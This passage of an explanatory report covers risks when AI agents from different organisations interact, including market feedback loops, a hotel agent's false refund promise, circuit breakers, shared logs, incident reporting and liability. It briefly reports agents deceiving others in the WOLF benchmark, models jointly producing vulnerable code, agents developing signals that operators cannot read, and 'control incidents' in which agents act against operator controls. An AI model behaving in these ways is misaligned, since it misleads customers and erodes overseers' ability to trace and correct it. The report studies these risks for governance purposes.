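4. The price no longer reflects the cost of generating power or real demand. A power-station failure, a change in the weather or a wave of selling then makes it fall sharply.

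In a simple model, the danger of such a loop depends on how much buying each price increase causes. Suppose a forecast raises the price by $4, and every $1 increase leads agents to buy enough to raise it by another *f* dollars. If *f* is below 1, the total increase in dollars is 4 ÷ (1 − *f*), so the price rises by $8 when *f* = 0.5 and by $40 when *f* = 0.9. If *f* is 1 or more, the price keeps rising until something else stops it. Darius and colleagues note that agents that sell when prices look too high help stabilise the market. In this model they lower *f*, so a market with many different trading strategies is safer than one where everybody follows the trend.

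The first step of the scenario is odd, because more wind and sun usually make electricity cheaper. A forecast shortage would be a more natural reason to buy. Darius and colleagues also assume that AI agents already trade at every level of the grid. But they cite evidence that participants in real energy markets followed each other during crises such as COVID-19, so the herding is plausible. To get from a price spike to a blackout, they describe a longer chain in which agents develop signals that human operators can't read, and an attacker exploits them.

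Risk scores can create a similar loop. Darius and colleagues' second scenario imagines a network of agents based on SyRI, a real Dutch system that estimated the risk of welfare fraud. Authorities used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods. Suppose 5% of households in each of two districts break a rule, but inspectors follow a risk score and visit 900 households in one district and 100 in the other. They find 45 violations in the first and 5 in the second. A system that learns from these totals could rate the first district nine times as risky and send even more inspectors there. If several agencies' agents share the score, each may take the others' ratings as confirmation.

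### What the 2010 Flash Crash can and cannot show

The best-known precedent is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Reid and colleagues put the temporary loss at roughly $1 trillion and list algorithmic trading as a contributor. US regulators found that one program had been selling a large block of stock-index futures at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' programs bought these contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster.

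The crash shows that programs can cause serious harm through a shared signal even when each one follows its own rules. But shopping agents may behave differently, partly because those programs followed fixed rules and used no language models. Traders also often buy something because they expect its price to rise, whereas a shopper's agent looks for a low price, needs only one insurance policy, and goes elsewhere if the price rises. Reid and colleagues therefore describe a different pattern, in which one insurer cuts its price and thousands of agents switch to it. The insurer responds by raising its price, and the agents all move to the next-cheapest one. Prices and customer numbers would swing back and forth, making it hard for insurers to plan.

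Shopping agents would also react more slowly than trading programs, which respond within fractions of a second. A language model usually takes seconds or minutes, and a shop may change its prices only once a day, so people would have more time to notice a problem. But competing firms wrote their own trading programs, whereas millions of shopping agents may run on a handful of models and respond to a price cut in the same way.

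Feedback can also do harm without a crash, because a market can look calm while customers pay too much. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing software. The programs didn't use language models. They had no way to communicate, but each could see how the others responded to its prices.

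### Delays and circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* stops or slows activity automatically when a measure crosses a limit. During the Flash Crash, one paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after. The pause gave buyers time to return before the programs could push the price down further.

Reid and colleagues suggest circuit breakers at two levels. A company can cap its own agent's spending and actions, which contains a runaway agent but does little when many agents act at once. If 10,000 agents are each limited to one purchase an hour, they can all stay within their limits and still buy the same thing in the same minute.

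A marketplace operator can watch for agents suddenly rushing to one seller and respond in stages, first slowing orders and then pausing trade. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the exact limits secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. The limits are hard to set because a rush could be a feedback loop or a response to a good offer. If a limit is too low, the operator will often block customers who have done nothing wrong.

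Another option is to require a delay between an agent's decision and the transaction. A delay gives people time to step in, but it doesn't weaken the loop by itself. In the electricity example, the price would still rise by $40 if every agent waited ten minutes and then bought as planned. To weaken the loop, agents would have to check the price again after the wait and be free to cancel. Delays of different lengths would work better than a uniform one because they would keep agents from all acting at once, as random delays do when thousands of agents retry a failed request.

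The operator of an electricity market can pause trading in contracts, but homes and factories keep using power, so supply still has to match demand during the pause. The grid would need a fallback that works without the trading agents, such as human operators who can tell power stations directly how much to produce.

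## Who can act when no single party is in charge

Nobody on the open web can take over when agents fail, because each company controls only its own agents. A power grid, by contrast, has an operator who can take over when the trading agents fail.

Suppose a customer asks a travel agency for a hotel room she can cancel. The agency's AI agent uses another company's search tool to question hotels' agents. One hotel's agent replies that a $2,400 booking is fully refundable. The agency's agent pays with the customer's card and tells her she can cancel. When her plans change, the hotel says the rate never allowed refunds, and she loses the $2,400.

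To deal with such a case, someone has to identify the cause, find out who authorised the booking, and work out who could have stopped it or tested for the fault. Reid and colleagues call these practices *attribution*, *authorisation*, *oversight* and *evaluation*. Because no single company runs all three systems, each can do only part of this work.

### Finding the cause

Any of the three companies could have introduced the error. The hotel's agent may have made up the refund policy, the search tool may have returned last year's terms, or the agency's agent may have dropped a condition such as "if you cancel before 1 June". The agency can rule out the last of these by checking its own log. To find out which of the other two happened, the agency needs records from the hotel or the tool's operator, and either may have a reason not to share them.

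Reid and colleagues suggest a shared log to which each company adds a signed record of what its agents did. If the hotel's record contains "non-refundable" and the tool's output contains "refundable", the tool is the likely source of the error. The hotel could still sign a false record, but it couldn't change it later. The evidence would be stronger if the hotel's agent had also signed its original message, because the tool's operator could then prove what it received.

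Sometimes no single step is clearly wrong. The hotel's agent might call the rate "flexible", the tool might list flexible rates under "free cancellation", and the agency's agent might then describe them as "fully refundable". Reid and colleagues call this *diffuse causation*. A complete log would show how the meaning changed, but it wouldn't settle who was to blame.

The customer also needs to know which company is responsible for an agent, possibly long after the agent has stopped running. At a July 2026 meeting of the IETF, the internet standards body, Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that sessions end and credentials expire, and asked whether the planned work would cover a durable owner for each agent (IETF, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, 2026). Another gap, listed in an IETF draft by Sarker et al. (2026), is that neither A2A nor MCP defines a verifiable record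 of how authority passed from one agent to the next.

Logging within a company is already well understood, and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires it. A marketplace operator could require agents to use a shared log before they can enter. On the open web, no widely trusted body issues agent identities, so a log may identify an agent only by a name that nobody can verify.

### Who authorised the booking

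The customer authorised a refundable room. The agency's agent had permission to spend $2,400, so the payment would have passed a check on the amount alone. To catch the problem, the agency would have had to make refundability a condition of payment and get the hotel to confirm it.

Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents state the terms in a structured form before they commit. For this booking, the form might contain:

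```json
{
  "room": "double",
  "nights": 6,
  "totalPrice": 2400,
  "refundable": true,
  "cancelBefore": "1 June"
}
```

The hotel could have ordinary software check the deal against its booking system and reject it if the rate is non-refundable. The agency can't run that check itself, because it can't see the hotel's records or what the hotel allows its agent to promise.

An agent can also exceed its authority by asking another agent to act for it. Security specialists call this the *confused deputy* problem. Suppose the hotel lets its booking agent, but not its chat agent, change refund terms. The chat agent asks the booking agent to mark the rate as refundable, and the booking agent assumes somebody has approved the request. The hotel can prevent this by checking authority again at each important step, but the agency can't tell whether it does.

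As in the earlier server purchase, the agency can't undo the deal by itself. It needs the hotel's cooperation, a dispute process or a court.

### Who could have stopped it

The agency could have required a person to approve the booking, but reviewers who approve hundreds of similar requests tend to stop looking closely. Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's workload and testing reviewers with planted errors. If the agency planted 20 bookings with false refund terms and its reviewers caught eight, it would know that they were missing 60% of such errors. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent, which is easy to overlook when their job is only to approve requests.

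Even careful reviewers see only their own company's cases. If the hotel's agent made the same false promise to customers of 50 agencies, each agency might see one complaint and treat it as a misunderstanding. The search tool's operator could see all 50 if the agencies reported their disputes to it. *Population-level monitoring* means looking across many agents for patterns that no single participant can see.

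A platform can monitor the agents that use it, but agents on the open web interact without one. Methods for combining partial data from volunteers are at an early stage, according to Reid and colleagues, and nobody has taken responsibility for running such a system. No standards body has brought operators together to agree on circuit breakers that work across platforms. It's also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it shut down a shared service to contain a failure, so it might face claims from customers who lost business.

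### Reporting what went wrong

Companies could warn each other about failures even without constant monitoring. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor mostly contain cases that have already become public. A company that discovers a fault internally has little reason to risk its reputation by reporting it. Reid and colleagues say there is still no collection of the subtler failures that companies regularly find internally.

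In October 2026, the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is their term for advanced AI. Three of the ten voluntary practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The document also recommends a channel for outsiders to report incidents.

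The advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. It defines a *control incident* as an event where agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A *near-miss* is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident.

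The false refund promise would probably qualify only if it broke a rule the hotel had set for its agent and the breach was significant. If an attacker had planted the false terms, the agencies would class the agent's action as "instructed", so it would not count as the main cause of a control incident. The customer loses the same amount either way. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims exposed, and the hotel case shows one way this can happen.

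### Who could have tested for it

The agency could have tested its own agent against an imitation hotel that gave false refund terms. Such tests are worth running because models are poor at spotting deception. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf. Agents in the deceiving role won 70% of its games, whereas the two sides win about equally often when skilled humans play.

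Agents can also do things together that none of them can do alone. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising the Cooperative AI Foundation's report, describes a study in which researchers asked models to produce vulnerable code. Single models succeeded less than 3% of the time, while two models working together succeeded 43% of the time. A safety test of either model alone would have missed most of this ability.

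The search tool's operator could offer a *joint test*, in which hotels and agencies connect copies of their agents to a practice version of the service. Testers could add a rate with confusing cancellation terms and check what the customer is told in the end. The test could reveal the "flexible" misunderstanding even though each agent passed its own tests. Some projects are building shared test environments, but Reid and colleagues still consider the methods an open research problem. Competing companies may also refuse to expose their agents to each other, and Gilbert + Tobin note that governments may have to intervene.

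A joint test can show that the hotel's agent is able to make false promises, but it can't prove that the agent never will, even after a hundred correct answers. The operator would also have to repeat the test as new agents join.

### What each party can do

| Party | What it can do | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers, such as the agency and the hotel | Limit what their agents may buy or promise, keep logs and check terms before payment | Inspect or correct each other's agents |
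| Model developers | Train models to ask about unclear terms, keep their reasoning readable and stagger updates so that agents don't all change at once | Know which terms a particular hotel offers |
| Platforms, such as the search tool | Require structured terms, keep a shared log, run joint tests and remove bad participants | Control deals made elsewhere |
| Protocol foundations | Add ways to record ownership, delegated authority and agreed terms | Make companies use them |
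| Standards bodies | Agree on common formats and test methods | Force companies to adopt them |
| Governments | Impose duties, fund shared services and give legal protection to those who report or stop failures | Easily enforce rules against operators abroad |

In the hotel case, the platform is best placed to act because it connects both sides and can set terms for them. But its operator may hesitate to remove a hotel that brings in a lot of commission. If the two agents had met directly on the open web, nobody would have been responsible for the platform's tasks.

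### Official guidance and law in late 2026

NIST started a programme on standards for AI agents in February 2026, covering security, identity and how agents work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST planned sessions with the finance, health and education sectors to inform later standards and possible guidance.

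NIST also proposed a project to produce a practical guide to agent identity, based on existing standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) limits the project at first to agents within enterprises, where companies have more control. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so the first stage would not help the travel agency check the hotel's agent.

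This order makes some sense, because many companies haven't yet secured their own agents. In August, NIST warned that people were deploying agents "with little regard for identity best practices", for example by leaving login keys unprotected in files. But better security within companies won't solve the whole problem. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST that many risks come from how organisations manage trust, including improvised lists of approved parties and weak ways to withdraw approval. In late October, NIST was still setting out basic principles in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

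The IETF's work deals more directly with agents from different organisations. In non-binding shows of hands at the July meeting, participants supported forming a group on agent communication by 154 to 51, but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. Some participants wanted a smaller task, such as a standard way to pass context between agents. Others asked why the communities behind A2A and MCP would rebuild their systems on a new layer. Stephen Farrell worried that nobody had yet shown that agents could pass complicated authorisation information safely.

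In 2026, Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and Australia's cyber agency and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Reid and colleagues list both as guidance on governing single agents, though they also cite Singapore's framework when discussing how to map data that crosses borders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, warns that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents fail and that interactions between agents add further risks.

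| Document or project | Binding? | Does it cover agents from different organisations? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's identity project | No | Not untrusted external agents in the first stage |
| US incident practices | No | Partly, through reports to affected parties |
| IETF work on agent communication | No | Yes, but the scope was unsettled in July |
| Singapore's framework | No | Mainly about an organisation's own agents |
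| Five Eyes guidance | No | Mainly about an organisation's own agents |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Describes the risks but sets no rules |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Only indirectly |

The EU AI Act places duties on companies that provide or use AI systems. Most of the strictest ones apply to "high-risk" uses, which include hiring and credit scoring but not booking a hotel. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents and have written agreements with the suppliers of many of the tools built into them. If the agency's system were high-risk, such an agreement might cover the search tool, but it would be a poor fit for the hotel's agent, an outside party that the agency's agent met through the tool. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, but it has no equivalent rule for agents that deal with each other.

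### Voluntary standards or legal duties

Supporters of voluntary standards argue that companies will adopt whatever helps them do business, and that rules written too early could lock in poor designs. Reporting comments that industry coalitions sent to NIST, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy says that policy should adapt as evidence about agents changes and that companies should assess their own systems.

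Let's Encrypt is an encouraging precedent. It gives websites free, automated certificates, which browsers use to check that they have reached the right site over an encrypted connection. It became nearly universal without a law requiring it, but somebody had to pay for it. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody has built an equivalent for agents, and that a company has no commercial reason to issue identities to agents it doesn't control.

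Companies can fail to build useful protection. For example, suppose ten companies could each join a shared log for $10,000 a year. Each company's records prevent $30,000 of losses, spread evenly across the group, so each member gains $3,000 from every company that joins.

| Who takes part | Yearly result for each participant |
|---|---|
| One company | $3,000 − $10,000 = a loss of $7,000 |
| All ten | $30,000 − $10,000 = a gain of $20,000 |

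All ten are better off if everyone joins, but any one of them could leave, save $7,000 and still benefit from the others' records. There may have been a similar gap between support and action at the July meeting, where 137 participants were willing to write or review documents but only 42 said they would implement the protocols. However, many of those present may not build such products at all.

A platform can solve this by accepting only companies that keep the log. On the open web, only governments could require it of everyone in their jurisdiction. A law could require certain results, such as records that a court can use and a reachable owner for each agent that takes payments, and leave the technical format to standards bodies. That would avoid writing one protocol into law while A2A and its rivals are still changing, but complying would still cost small businesses money.

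### Who pays the customer

The law is clearest when a company's own software misleads a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him.

The hotel case is harder because three companies contributed to what the customer was told. She dealt only with the agency, which may not have been careless. Gilbert + Tobin list three unsettled questions: which agent was mainly responsible, whether its developer or user should have expected harm from an interaction with a stranger's agent, and how to divide the cost when several agents contributed.

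One option is to make the agency refund the customer and then recover the money from whoever caused the error. The customer wouldn't have to investigate three companies' software, and the agency would have a reason to check refund terms. But the agency might be unable to recover $2,400 from a hotel abroad. Some agencies would then deal only with large, familiar hotels, which would hurt honest small ones.

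Missing records make the agency's claim harder to prove. A court or marketplace could presume that a company was at fault if it can't produce its part of the log. This would give companies a reason to keep records even when others benefit most from them. The presumption wouldn't settle the "flexible" case, where the records are complete and each step looks reasonable. For that case, the companies would need to agree in advance on a rule, such as an equal split of $800 each.

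None of these rules works against an agent with no identifiable owner. At the IETF meeting, Thomas Hardjono asked whether the proposed framework would include ownership mechanisms to show who is legally liable, and said the American Bar Association was interested. Some legal scholars discuss whether agents could become legal persons, but an agent without money couldn't repay the customer even if a court ruled against it. If nobody can trace the hotel's agent to a business, the customer can recover her $2,400 only from the agency, the search tool's operator or her card company.
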